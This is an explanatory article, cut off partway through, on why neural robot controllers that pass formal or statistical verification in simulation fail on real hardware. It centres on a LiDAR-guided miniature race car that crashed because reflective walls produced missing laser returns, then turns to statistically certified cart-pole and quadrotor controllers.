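# When learned robot controllers verified in simulation fail on real hardware

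## What it means to verify a controller in simulation

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that turns sensor measurements into commands for a machine's motors, steering or brakes. Engineers train it on recorded data or by trial and error, usually in a simulator because crashes there don't damage hardware. They also do much of their checking in simulation before connecting the controller to a physical machine. Sometimes the check is a mathematical proof that the controller never does something forbidden, but more often it is a long series of simulated test runs.

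Controllers that pass these checks still fail on hardware. They hit walls, drift off course, or shake motors until they overheat. How this can happen even after a correct proof depends on what the check established and which system it covered.

### A car between two walls

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes a miniature race car that must drive down a corridor at constant throttle without touching the walls. Its verified controllers later hit walls. The controller is a neural network, and its only sensor is a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions. Ten times a second, the network receives these distances and outputs a steering angle of at most 15 degrees to either side.

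A simulator needs equations for how the car responds. Ivanov and colleagues used a bicycle model, which reduces the car to four numbers: two for position (x, y), one for speed (v) and one for heading (θ). With steering angle δ and distance L between the axles, the car moves according to

x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = (v / L) tan δ

where the prime means rate of change, and a fourth equation lets the speed settle at a value that the throttle fixes. The LiDAR gets equations as well. If a wall is a distance d away, a beam that leaves the car at an angle α from the shortest line to that wall travels d / cos α. All these equations together are the plant model, which stands for the machine and its surroundings. The model is tidy. The car always moves exactly where it points, and every laser beam comes back from the wall it hits.

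The network and the car then act on each other without pause. A steering command changes the heading, the new heading changes the next set of distances, and those distances determine the next command. This is the closed loop. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) puts a car of the same type into two lines:

X(t+1) = f(X(t), NN(Y(t)))
Y(t) = g(X(t), W(t))

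Here X is the state of the car, Y the LiDAR reading, W the sensor noise, f the car model, g the LiDAR model and NN the network.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) distinguishes closed-loop verification from "open-loop" verification, which analyses the network alone. A network can give a sensible-looking steering angle for every possible scan and still steer the car into the wall, because small errors add up over several seconds. Closed-loop analysis is harder. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that each output of the network influences its next input, so any looseness in the computed bounds compounds over time.

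### Three grades of simulated evidence

Formal verification is the strongest grade because it proves that every behaviour the model allows satisfies a stated property. Ivanov and colleagues required that the car, started anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the corridor, never come within 0.3 m of either wall for 7 seconds. The strip contains infinitely many starting points, too many to simulate one by one, but reachability analysis covers them all at once. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) summarises the usual procedure. A program computes a set that contains every state the modelled system could be in after one step, computes the next set from that one, and so on. It then checks whether any set overlaps the unsafe region.

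The sets are deliberately too large because the exact ones generally can't be computed. If an oversized set stays clear of the walls, the true set does too, but if it touches a wall, the result is inconclusive. The car may be unsafe, or the bounds may just be loose. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into smaller pieces and try again.

Statistical verification gives up the word "every". The engineer fixes a probability distribution over scenarios, where a scenario is a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances such as sensor noise. A program draws scenarios at random and simulates each. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, state the certificate that comes out: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of meeting a scenario that violates the property is at most ε. (This δ is a tolerated error, unrelated to the steering angle.)

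In the simplest version, if the true probability of a violation were above ε, N independent runs would all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. One picks N large enough to bring this bound below δ. For ε = δ = 0.01, 459 runs without a violation are enough. Lowering ε to one in a million with the same δ takes about 4.6 million runs.

The method only needs to run the network, so it works however large or opaque the network is. But a bound of 1 percent still allows a crash in one out of a hundred scenarios, drawn from a distribution the engineer chooses. If strong gusts are rare in that distribution, a controller that crashes in every strong gust can pass. Curcio and colleagues call policies with this certificate "formally verified", so readers have to check whether the phrase refers to a proof or to a test on sampled scenarios.

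Any check weaker than a statistical certificate is simulation validation, in which the engineer runs the controller in a simulator and reports how often it reached the goal or how closely it followed a path. Validation can be demanding, and some teams use falsification, a deliberate search for a scenario in which the controller fails. A failure found this way proves that the modelled system is unsafe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), points out that a search that finds no failure doesn't prove the system safe. Ten thousand passed tests may be nearly as good as a statistical certificate, and fall short only because, for example, nobody stated the distribution of scenarios or the team kept tuning the controller on the scenarios it was testing with.

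Some published studies combine different grades of evidence. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to drive a wheeled robot around obstacles and proved bounds on the network's output when its inputs are slightly wrong. Then, at each state the robot had passed through, they took nine commands from within those bounds and simulated the motion for a single control interval to check for collisions. The bounds are proven, but the collision check covers only a sample of commands. He and colleagues write that it is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety, so as evidence about the closed loop, it counts as simulation validation.

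### Where the real machine comes in

A formal result about a controller has this form:

every run of model M from initial set X₀ satisfies property P.

The survey by Manganaris and colleagues expresses essentially all the proof methods it covers in this form, which does not mention a physical machine. To conclude that the machine satisfies P, we also need the premise that M covers the machine, meaning that M has a run matching whatever the machine does when it starts in X₀. No proof about M can establish this premise, because the premise compares equations with a physical object, so such a result is a model-relative proof. Measurements can make the premise more or less credible.

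*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a simple example that involves no learning. A controller regulates the flow into a water tank with current level x and maximum level m. It makes a new decision at least once every T seconds and never commands an inflow above (m − x)/T. The level can therefore rise by at most m − x before the next decision, so it cannot exceed m. The same argument applies to every later decision, so the tank never overflows.

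The model assumes that the water level changes at exactly the commanded rate. Suppose the real valve lets through 5 percent more than the command. If the controller asks for the largest permitted inflow and waits the full T seconds, the level rises past m by 5 percent of the distance it had left, and the tank overflows. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a perfect valve. Mitsch and Platzer write that the guarantee holds when the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off". They use the word "validation" only for checking the model against the real system, not for testing a controller in a simulator.

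If a machine starts inside X₀ and violates P even though the proof is correct, then M did not cover the machine. The useful next step is to find the effect that the equations left out. A machine can also stay safe when the model is wrong in many small ways, so safe operation does not show that the model is accurate. This is partly why it is hard to say what a proof about an imperfect model is worth.

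Statistical certificates and simulated tests both require the model to match reality, and a statistical certificate also requires the distribution of scenarios to match.

### What counts as a failure to transfer

A transfer failure is a crash, a violated property or a marked loss of performance that occurs on hardware but that the simulated evidence did not predict. A safety violation is behavior that the check was supposed to rule out, such as the car touching the wall. When only performance suffers, the car stays safe but does its job worse, for example by zigzagging down the corridor or taking twice as long. This may not contradict any proof, because the proved property often concerns only safety.

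In simulation, He and colleagues' robot reached its goal in 98.3 percent of runs and collided in 1.7 percent. In 500 trials on a physical Clearpath Jackal, in a laboratory with the same layout, it reached the goal in 90.0 percent and collided in 8.0 percent. Collisions therefore account for most of the drop in successes. The remaining 2 percent of physical runs presumably ran out of time. Results varied between training runs (by 4.9 percentage points in simulation), so the size of the increase in collisions is uncertain.

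I think the safety rate is the most informative number. This is the share of states that passed the nine-command check, and it was almost the same in simulation (99.1 percent) and on the robot (99.2 percent).

A collision takes up only the last few states of a run, and the check uses a simple motion model to predict just one control interval ahead. He and his colleagues attribute the drop to sensor noise and actuation delays, but they don't test either separately. The simulation also used a different robot, a TurtleBot3. They describe the outcome as successful transfer, which is fair given the success rate but harder to accept given the collisions.

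### How common the problem is, and the standard remedy

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on hardware. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of the field, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. Their "reality gap" is the mismatch between the simulated and the real environment. Their "performance gap" belongs to one particular policy π and corresponds to the sim-to-real gap as just defined:

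|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected total reward, the score that training tries to raise. A policy that tolerates the mismatch can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. Because J is an average, a rare crash barely moves it, so anyone interested in safety has to look at individual runs as well.

The review lists many mismatches between simulators and real hardware. Real joints flex, friction changes with speed, and sensor noise depends on lighting and temperature. Real robots also have latency, the delay between a measurement and the moment the command based on it takes effect. Simulators rarely include batteries, so they miss voltage sag, the drop in battery voltage under load and as the battery discharges, which lowers the available thrust or torque.

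The level at which the network commands the machine also matters. On a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, a rotor-level command sets each motor directly. A thrust-and-rate command sets the drone's total thrust and rotation speeds, and a fast conventional inner controller then sets the motors.

Aljalbout and colleagues call closing the gap between simulation and reality one of the most pressing challenges in robotics. They also list successes with controllers trained in simulation, including four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and drones that beat human champions at racing. A single failure rate for the field would be hard to compute because many groups measure success by criteria specific to their own task. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) write in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* that policies trained purely in simulation frequently prove unsafe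 or unreliable on hardware, and that engineers often need several rounds of refinement with real data.

The most widely used remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary simulator parameters such as mass, friction, delay, sensor noise and lighting from run to run during training. The policy has to do well across the whole range, which engineers hope includes the real machine. A range that is too narrow misses the real machine, but one that is too wide can, as Curcio, Cao and Caccamo note, include situations that no controller could handle, which makes training erratic and the resulting policy worse. Some teams therefore start with a narrow range and widen it as the policy improves. Randomization also cannot vary an effect that the simulator lacks. If the equations contain no battery, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce a battery running down, although a policy trained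 on enough variety may happen to cope with it. Because randomization is a training method, it provides no evidence of safety by itself, and someone still has to verify or test the trained policy.

Each of the following cases includes a named machine, a stated form of simulated evidence, a reported hardware result and a cause that the researchers either diagnosed or proposed. A diagnosed cause is stronger evidence than a proposed one because someone tested it, either by adding the suspected effect to the simulator and reproducing the failure or by removing it from the machine and seeing the failure go away. Most of the cases rest on simulation validation. Few involve a formal proof, partly because proof tools handle only small networks. He and colleagues, for example, kept theirs to 26 units per hidden layer so that their tool could process it. Because the cases were picked for their failures,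 they can help explain how transfer fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

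## A racing car with a proved neural controller that hit the walls

A miniature race car is one of the few machines on which researchers have tested a neural controller after proving it safe. Ivanov and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, released the study as a preprint in 2019 and published a revised version in 2020. They trained twelve controllers and proved most of them safe in a model of a corridor. They tested each one in twenty runs in a real corridor with the same dimensions, ten with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. With the surfaces exposed, the car hit a wall in more than a third of the runs, and one controller that they had proved safe crashed in all ten.

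### The model of the car and its sensor

The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racer built for a competition between autonomous cars. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle at a much lower speed. Their bicycle model is kinematic, meaning that it follows from geometry and leaves out tyre forces. With the constants they measured, its speed equation becomes

v′ = 1.633 (2.4 − v)

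so the car settles at 2.4 m/s. The axles are 0.45 m apart. At top speed and the full 15 degrees of steering, the heading changes by about 82 degrees per second, so a right-angle turn takes about 1.1 seconds, or eleven steering commands. The car covers 24 cm between one command and the next. The corridor is 1.5 m wide according to Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), who returned to the same car in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*. A few bad commands in a row can therefore be enough for a crash.

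The full bicycle model also contains a slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. Ivanov and colleagues set it to zero because most verification tools can't process the arctangent in its formula. At full steering the formula gives about 7.6 degrees, but they saw no significant loss of accuracy in the model's predictions.

The LiDAR produces 1,081 rays over 270 degrees. Ivanov and colleagues capped the range at 5 m because their unit was unreliable beyond that, and hardware problems limited them to the middle 230 degrees. The twelve networks receive 21 rays from that span, spaced 11.5 degrees apart.

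Near a turn, a ray can reach any of four walls. The model compares the ray's angle with the angles to the two corners of the turn to pick the wall, and then applies the cosine formula. Even this ideal sensor is hard to analyse, because when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall, a small change in its angle changes its length a lot. If the wall is 0.75 m away, rotating a ray from 80 to 81 degrees off the perpendicular lengthens it from 4.32 m to 4.79 m, while rotating it from 10 to 11 degrees lengthens it by about 2 mm. A tiny uncertainty in the car's heading can therefore become a large uncertainty in the network's input.

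All twelve networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. Ivanov and colleagues trained six of them with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. They trained the other six with TD3, a later variant that uses two critics to make training more stable. The car earned 10 points for each time step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On straights, they also subtracted 0.05 times the square of the steering angle. With the angle in degrees, full steering lost 11.25 points, more than the step earned. They wanted gentle steering partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

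### How Verisig turns a network into differential equations

Engineers already had reachability tools for hybrid systems, which follow one set of differential equations for a while and then jump to another, as a heating system does when its thermostat switches. Neural networks don't have this form, but *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to rewrite them so that one tool could analyse the network and the machine together.

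The trick relies on the smooth S-shaped function that each unit of the network applies to its input. One such function is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), whose slope depends only on its own value: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a fixed input x, define g(t) = σ(tx). Then

g(0) = 0.5,  g′ = x g (1 − g),  g(1) = σ(x)

Instead of evaluating σ(x), the tool can start g at 0.5 and let this differential equation run for one unit of artificial time. The race car's networks use tanh, a related function for which g starts at 0 and follows g′ = x(1 − g²).

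Each hidden layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system, with one such equation per unit. The car doesn't move while the system goes through these modes. When the artificial clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode. The jump multiplies the units' final values by the next layer's weights, adds the biases, and resets the clock and the units.

A small network from the Verisig paper shows how a range of inputs determines a range of outputs. It has two inputs, a between 2 and 3 and b between 1 and 2. The first hidden unit computes σ(0.3a + 0.2b + 0.1). The argument of σ lies between 0.9 and 1.4, so the unit's value lies between 0.71 and 0.80. The second unit computes σ(0.1a + 0.5b + 0.2), which lies between 0.71 and 0.82. The output is three times the first unit plus five times the second, so it must lie between about 5.69 and 6.49. Simple arithmetic is enough for this network because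 every weight is positive. In general, some weights are negative and the units depend on one another, so a reachability tool is needed to compute the bounds.

For the car, Verisig joins the network's hybrid system to the equations of the car and the LiDAR. A set of possible positions, speeds and headings gives a range of readings for each of the 21 rays. Those ranges pass through the network's layers to give a range of steering angles, and the bicycle model then moves the whole set forward by 0.1 seconds. Seventy cycles cover the 7-second horizon, in which the car takes the first right turn and reaches roughly the middle of the next corridor. A program called Flow* computes the sets, storing each as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. Verisig translates the network into a hybrid system exactly, so the approximation comes from Flow*. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues sped up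 the computation in the journal version of the method, *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, by replacing the sigmoid with a Taylor series that has a worst-case error bound.

### Why the starting strip had to be cut up

If Verisig processed the whole 20 cm starting strip as one set, the set would include some cars that the network steers left and others that it steers right. The next set and every later one would have to allow for both commands. After a second or two, the set would probably touch a wall even if no single car did.

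Ivanov and colleagues therefore cut the strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide and ran a separate proof for each of the 40 pieces. If that failed, they tried 0.2 cm (100 pieces) and then 0.1 cm (200 pieces). They stopped after 10 hours on the smallest pieces and recorded the analysis as unfinished.

Such an inconclusive result can still be a useful warning. In the original Verisig paper, Ivanov and colleagues applied the same splitting to Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They wanted to prove that the network always earned at least 90 points, and they succeeded for twelve of the thirteen pieces. In the piece that failed, they then found a starting position that earned only 88.

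The race car also takes longer to verify because Verisig has to follow both possibilities separately when a ray might hit either of two walls. For the 21-ray controllers with proofs, the average number of such paths ranged from 1.3 to 3. A single piece took between about 1 and 6.4 hours, with only around a tenth of that time spent on the network and the rest on the car and its sensor. The slowest controller's 40 pieces would take more than ten days one after another, although an 80-core machine could process many at once. With 41 rays, one controller passed on 98 of 100 pieces, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours. No controller with 61 rays passed.

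These proofs also depend heavily on one tool, Verisig. Ivanov and colleagues could not express the LiDAR model in any other tool they considered. When the car came up as a possible benchmark for other groups in an online discussion, *2020 Benchmark Proposal*, the user ttj suggested leaving it out that year because probably nobody could analyse it without Verisig.

### What happened in the real corridor

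The table lists all twelve controllers. The safe-run columns give the number of runs, out of ten, in which the car did not touch a wall.

| Controller | Proof in preprint | Proof in published version | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | yes | yes | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | yes | yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | no | no | 10 | 8 |
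| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | no | yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | no | yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | no | no | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | yes | yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | yes | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | yes | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | yes | yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | yes | yes | 9 | 9 in preprint, 5 in published version |
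| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | no (tool crashed) | yes | 9 | 9 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. With them exposed, the number of safe runs was 76 in the preprint and 72 in the published version.

The difference of four comes from a single TD3 controller, and the published paper doesn't comment on it. Waite and colleagues, who include Ivanov, later listed that controller at 90 percent, which matches the preprint. It's unclear which figure is right. The verification results changed more, from seven controllers with proofs in the preprint to ten in the published version, because three more analyses succeeded. Waite and colleagues write that all twelve had proofs, but neither version's table supports this. Ten were formally verified in closed loop, and the other two were only validated in simulation.

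The hardware test also used a weaker safety criterion than the proof. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls, but on hardware they counted a run as unsafe only if the car hit one. A car that passed 10 cm from a wall would violate the proved property but still count as safe, so the crash counts are a lower bound on the number of violations.

### Walls that read as open space

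A LiDAR measures distance by timing light that bounces back from an obstacle. If a laser beam hits a metallic or other shiny surface at an angle, most of the light can bounce away from the sensor. The reading is then the same as if nothing were in the way. Parts of the wall are missing from the scans that Ivanov and colleagues recorded before crashes.

A network trained on ideal scans treats a long reading as an open corridor. An apparent gap in the wall probably resembles the start of a turn, so the network may steer into it. The error is also much larger than ordinary sensor noise. A wall less than a metre away can produce a reading of 5 m, and that reading can recur at every time step while the car is near the same surface.

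Several pieces of evidence support this diagnosis. Ivanov and colleagues parked the car at a known position, compared real scans with the model's predictions, and found that more than 90 percent of the unreflected rays matched to within 5 cm. They attribute the larger errors to uncertainty about the car's orientation. When they covered most of the reflective surfaces, the number of crashes fell from 44 (or 48) to 11. They also blame LiDAR faults for the remaining crashes, since they couldn't cover every surface, and they show a faulty scan from one of those runs.

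The researchers also simulated the fault by making five rays disappear at random around the turn, and reran four of the controllers. DDPG 64 no. 1 was safe in 24 percent of the simulated runs and in none of its ten hardware runs with exposed surfaces. DDPG 128 no. 2 was safe in 51 percent of the simulated runs and four of the ten on hardware. TD3 64 no. 1 and TD3 128 no. 1 were safe in 75 and 83 percent of the simulated runs, and each was safe in nine of ten on hardware. The rates don't match exactly, but the same two controllers did worst in both settings. Since removing the effect from the corridor prevented most crashes and adding it to the simulator reproduced them, I think the cause is about as well established as it could be in a study of this size. The car's motion seems to have played little part.

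Ivanov and colleagues knew about the missing rays, but neither DDPG nor TD3 produced a controller that could cope with them, even with standard methods such as randomizing the starting conditions and adding measurement noise. They suggest that the jump between a normal reading and a reflected one is too large. They propose using convolutional networks, or recurrent networks, which carry information from one scan to the next and could detect that a wall had disappeared implausibly fast. Convolutional networks would be hard to verify with their tool, because it has to convert each convolutional layer into a much larger fully connected one.

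### Did a proof predict safe driving?

Ivanov and colleagues write that with the surfaces covered, the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". They don't report a direct check of this, but their tables allow one. The following figures total the safe runs in those tables for controllers with and without a proof.

| | Covered, with proof | Covered, without proof | Exposed, with proof | Exposed, without proof |
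|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 64 of 70 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 47 of 70 (67%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Published version | 90 of 100 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 64 of 100 (64%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

With the surfaces covered, there is no sign of a correlation, since controllers without a proof did about as well as those with one. Ivanov and colleagues may mean only that controllers with a proof were usually safe in a corridor resembling the model. That is true, but the controllers without a proof, which had trained in the same model, were usually safe there too.

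With the surfaces exposed, controllers with a proof did better than those without, by 9 percentage points in the preprint and 24 in the published version. Most of this difference seems to come from the training algorithm. TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 exposed runs (54 in the preprint) and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. In the preprint, the worst TD3 controller did better than the best DDPG controller. All six TD3 controllers have a proof in the published version, which raises the safety rate of the group with proofs.

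Controllers with and without a proof can be compared fairly only if the same algorithm trained them. In the published version, DDPG controllers with a proof were safe in 14 of 40 exposed runs (35 percent), and those without were safe in 8 of 20 (40 percent). The preprint has a larger gap in the same direction, with controllers safe in 2 of 20 runs with a proof and 20 of 40 without. TD3 controllers can't be compared this way in the published version because all of them passed verification.

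Ivanov and colleagues also suggest that a controller that needs smaller pieces for its proof reacts more strongly to small changes in its input, and so might also react badly to faulty scans. Their examples are DDPG 64 no. 1, which needed 0.2 cm pieces in both versions, and DDPG 128 no. 2, which did not pass in the preprint and needed 0.2 cm pieces in the published version. Both crashed often. The idea is plausible, and it fits the TD3 controllers well, which all passed with 0.5 cm pieces in the published version, but it doesn't fit the other DDPG controllers. In the published version, DDPG 64 no. 2 passed with 0.5 cm pieces but was safe in only 2 of 10 exposed runs. DDPG 128 no. 1 needed 0.2 cm pieces and DDPG 64 no. 3 never passed, yet each was safe in 8.

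All of these comparisons are weak because the sample is effectively twelve controllers, only two of them without a proof in the published version. Ten runs of one controller in one corridor don't count as ten independent tests of whether proofs help. The data can't rule out a modest benefit, but they show that a controller with a proof in this model could still crash every time, because the real corridor violated the model's assumption that every ray returns from the wall it hits.

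### Longer proofs and a learned fault model

Later work extended the proofs to longer drives and more realistic sensor models. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues divided the track into five kinds of segment (straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right) and trained a separate controller for each. Another network guesses the segment type from the LiDAR scan. They proved that the car gets safely from the entry region of each segment to its exit region, even when the guess is wrong, and that each exit region leads safely into the next segment. The result covers any track built from these segments, however long, but only in a simulation model, so it doesn't address the LiDAR reflections that the physical car encounters.

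To account for the reflections, Waite and colleagues kept the ideal LiDAR model and added a second network that predicts which of the 21 rays will fail at a given position and heading. If it flags a ray, the model replaces that reading with the maximum range. They chose a yes-or-no prediction because a network that outputs distances is continuous. To represent a sudden jump from a short reading to 5 m, it would also have to produce all the values in between, and the proof would have to cover those values even though they don't occur on the real car.

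Waite and colleagues trained this fault model on 115 recorded runs from the original experiments. The recordings contain LiDAR scans but not the car's position, so they estimated the positions with a particle filter, which tracks many guesses at once and gives more weight to those that fit the scans. The largest network they tried predicted every ray correctly in 100 percent of the scans. For the proof they used a smaller one, with five layers of 100 units, which did so in 87 percent. They measured both figures on the training data because they had too few runs to set any aside for testing.

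As another check, they simulated all twelve controllers with the fault model switched on. For many of them, the share of safe runs was close to the hardware result. But DDPG 128 no. 2 was safe in 88 percent of simulated runs and only 40 percent of real ones, and DDPG 128 no. 3 was safe in 29 percent of simulated runs and none of the real ones. In both cases the fault model was too optimistic, which is more dangerous for a safety proof than being too pessimistic.

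Because the original controllers crash under these faults, Waite and colleagues added a "denoiser", a small network meant to turn a faulty scan back into the ideal one before it reaches the controller. They then proved that one controller, TD3 64 no. 2, takes the first right turn without crashing from anywhere in the 20 cm strip. The proof stops 2.5 m from the left wall of the second corridor, roughly where the recordings end.

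The proof needed 8,236 pieces. Most were 0.025 mm wide, 200 times narrower than the 5 mm pieces that had been enough for the same controller with an ideal sensor. Each piece took about three hours on average, which adds up to 2.8 years if they are run one after another. The fault model, learned from one corridor, always predicts the same missing rays for a given position and heading, but reflections on a real car may vary from run to run. Waite and colleagues left the hardware test to future work, so they have a formal proof against a more realistic model but no evidence yet about whether the car crashes less.

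### Statistical bounds on sensor errors

Another approach is to bound the perception system's errors without modelling their causes. In early 2025, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* introduced such a method, citing LiDAR reflections as an effect that ray-tracing models can't easily capture. Its case study was Mountain Car. In December 2025, Geng, Waite and colleagues applied an improved version to the race car in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*.

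Their car uses a network and a particle filter to estimate from the scan how far it is from its intended path in distance and heading, rather than passing the scan straight to a neural controller. A conventional controller then applies a simple rule, steering fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the combined error, so the learned part is the perception.

Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs and recorded the perception error at every step. They divided the floor plan into regions and noted each run's largest error in each region. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to compute a bound for each region. They sorted the largest errors from N runs in ascending order and took the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound. With probability at least 1 − α, a new run's largest error in that region will not exceed this bound. The values of α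 for all the regions add up to 5 percent, so a new run stays within the bounds everywhere with probability at least 95 percent. This guarantee requires the new run to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

The errors concentrate near the corner, so a single bound large enough for the corner would make the reachable sets needlessly large everywhere else. Dividing the floor into regions avoids this. Geng and colleagues gave the regional bounds to Verisig, which computed the reachable sets for 50 steps, or 5 seconds. With enough regions, the car stayed more than 20 cm from every wall, with 95 percent confidence. Each of these analyses took about 150 to 230 hours.

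This result combines formal verification of the car's motion with a statistical guarantee about perception. But the 4,000 runs came from a simulator, and the paper mentions reflections only as motivation. In a corridor with shiny surfaces, the errors would follow a different distribution and the 95 percent figure would no longer apply. The method could in principle use errors recorded on the physical car if someone measured the car's true position during each run.

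### How far the work had got by 2026

Other groups have used missing rays as a test case without attempting a proof about them. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) studies how to monitor the car's safety while it drives. It simulates one of the DDPG controllers with 64 units on a square track, with three or five rays missing or with random noise of up to 1 m on the readings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does verify a car with 21 LiDAR rays, but in an idealised model where the car moves one grid square at a time. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (March 2026) tested racing controllers with deliberately degraded LiDAR while they tried to overtake a slower opponent, but only in a simulator.

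None of these studies reports driving the physical car with a controller proved safe under reflections. The nearest hardware result is for a slower machine, a wheeled indoor robot called the Hello Robot Stretch 2. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes moving a verified safety module from simulation to this robot without retraining the module or repeating the proof. The module takes 11 LiDAR distances between 0 and 3 m as input. Software on the robot reduces the 1,080 raw measurements to those 11, filters out isolated bad readings, averages the last three to five scans and cuts off anything above 3 m. The verified module remains usable as long as the processed readings stay within the bounds and conventions of the original verification.

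This filtering should work well when a ray drops out briefly. The race car's fault was harder to filter because several rays failed together and kept failing. Averaging over three to five scans at 10 scans per second takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which the car travels roughly 0.7 to 1.2 m. A check on the bounds wouldn't catch the fault either. If a shiny wall returns no light in scan after scan, the processed reading is 3 m, a valid input that means open space.

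## Statistically verified controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor

The proofs about the racing car took hours for each thin slice of its starting strip. Statistical verification takes less computing time because it only needs simulated runs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) used it on a quadrotor and on a cart-pole, a cart on a rail that balances a hinged pole. The final neural controllers passed verification in simulation and then worked on both physical machines. Other certified controllers failed, including two that crashed a real quadrotor in a follow-up study.

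### The two machines

The cart-pole's network receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. It outputs a force of up to 10 N to bring the cart to a commanded position with the pole upright. A run is safe if the cart stays within 35 cm of the centre, the pole stays within 0.8 radians (46 degrees) of vertical, and both speeds stay within set limits.

The quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, for position, orientation and their rates of change. The network outputs a thrust of up to 15 N for each rotor, and has to make the quadrotor fly to a given point and hover there. Both networks run 50 times a second.

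The quadrotor's safety limits allow it to fly up to 4 m from the origin in either horizontal direction. The indoor cage for the real flights is only 4 by 4 m, so a flight could satisfy the verified property and still hit the side of the cage.

### A controller with a Lyapunov certificate

The method starts from a conventional controller and a region in which that controller is provably safe. Curcio and colleagues write the machine's motion as

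s(t+1) = A s(t) + B a(t) + f′(s(t), a(t), w(t))

where s is the state, a the command and w the disturbance. The matrices A and B give a linear approximation of the machine, and f′ contains everything else, including nonlinear effects, modelling errors and wind. To get a proof, they drop f′ and use a linear controller a = F s. The closed loop is then s(t+1) = Ā s(t), with Ā = A + BF.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step. Here the function is V(s) = sᵀPs, which shrinks if ĀᵀPĀ − P is negative definite, meaning that sᵀ(ĀᵀPĀ − P)s is below zero for every nonzero s. The states with V(s) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, and a machine that starts inside it never leaves because V only falls. An optimization program chooses F and P so that the ellipsoid lies within the safety limits. It does this by solving linear matrix inequalities, hence the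 name LMI controller.

This formal proof covers every starting state in the ellipsoid and has no time limit, but it applies to a linear system with no outside disturbance. For example, in one dimension, if s(t+1) = 0.9 s(t), the state goes to zero and V = s² falls by 19 percent per step. If a constant disturbance w is added at each step, the state goes to 10w instead, since 0.9 × 10w + w = 10w. Any w above 0.1 eventually drives the state out of the "safe" region |s| ≤ 1.

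### Training, looking for failures and enlarging the region

The neural controller starts with the same ellipsoid, but it trains in a nonlinear simulator. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw starting states from the region, keep a representative few, and train the network on them.
2. Draw new scenarios at random and simulate each. Record any in which the network breaks a limit or earns less reward than a promised minimum.
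3. If there are failures, add them to the training scenarios, train again, and restart the verification from scratch.
4. If there are none, lengthen the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat. If no network passes on the larger region, go back to the last verified one and lock that axis. Stop when every axis is locked.

Training uses an evolution strategy. The program picks a random change to all the network's weights, simulates one copy with the change added and one with it subtracted, and shifts the weights towards whichever copy did better. It does this for many random changes at once, on the scenarios where the current network does worst.

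The final controller has two versions. Curr-ES trains without noise, while the robust version, Curr-ES-R, trains with random errors of about 5 percent in each sensor reading and 1 percent of the command range in each command. These errors average zero and change at every time step, so they largely cancel over a run, unlike the errors caused by a steady wind or a wrong value for the drone's mass.

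### How many clean runs the certificate needs

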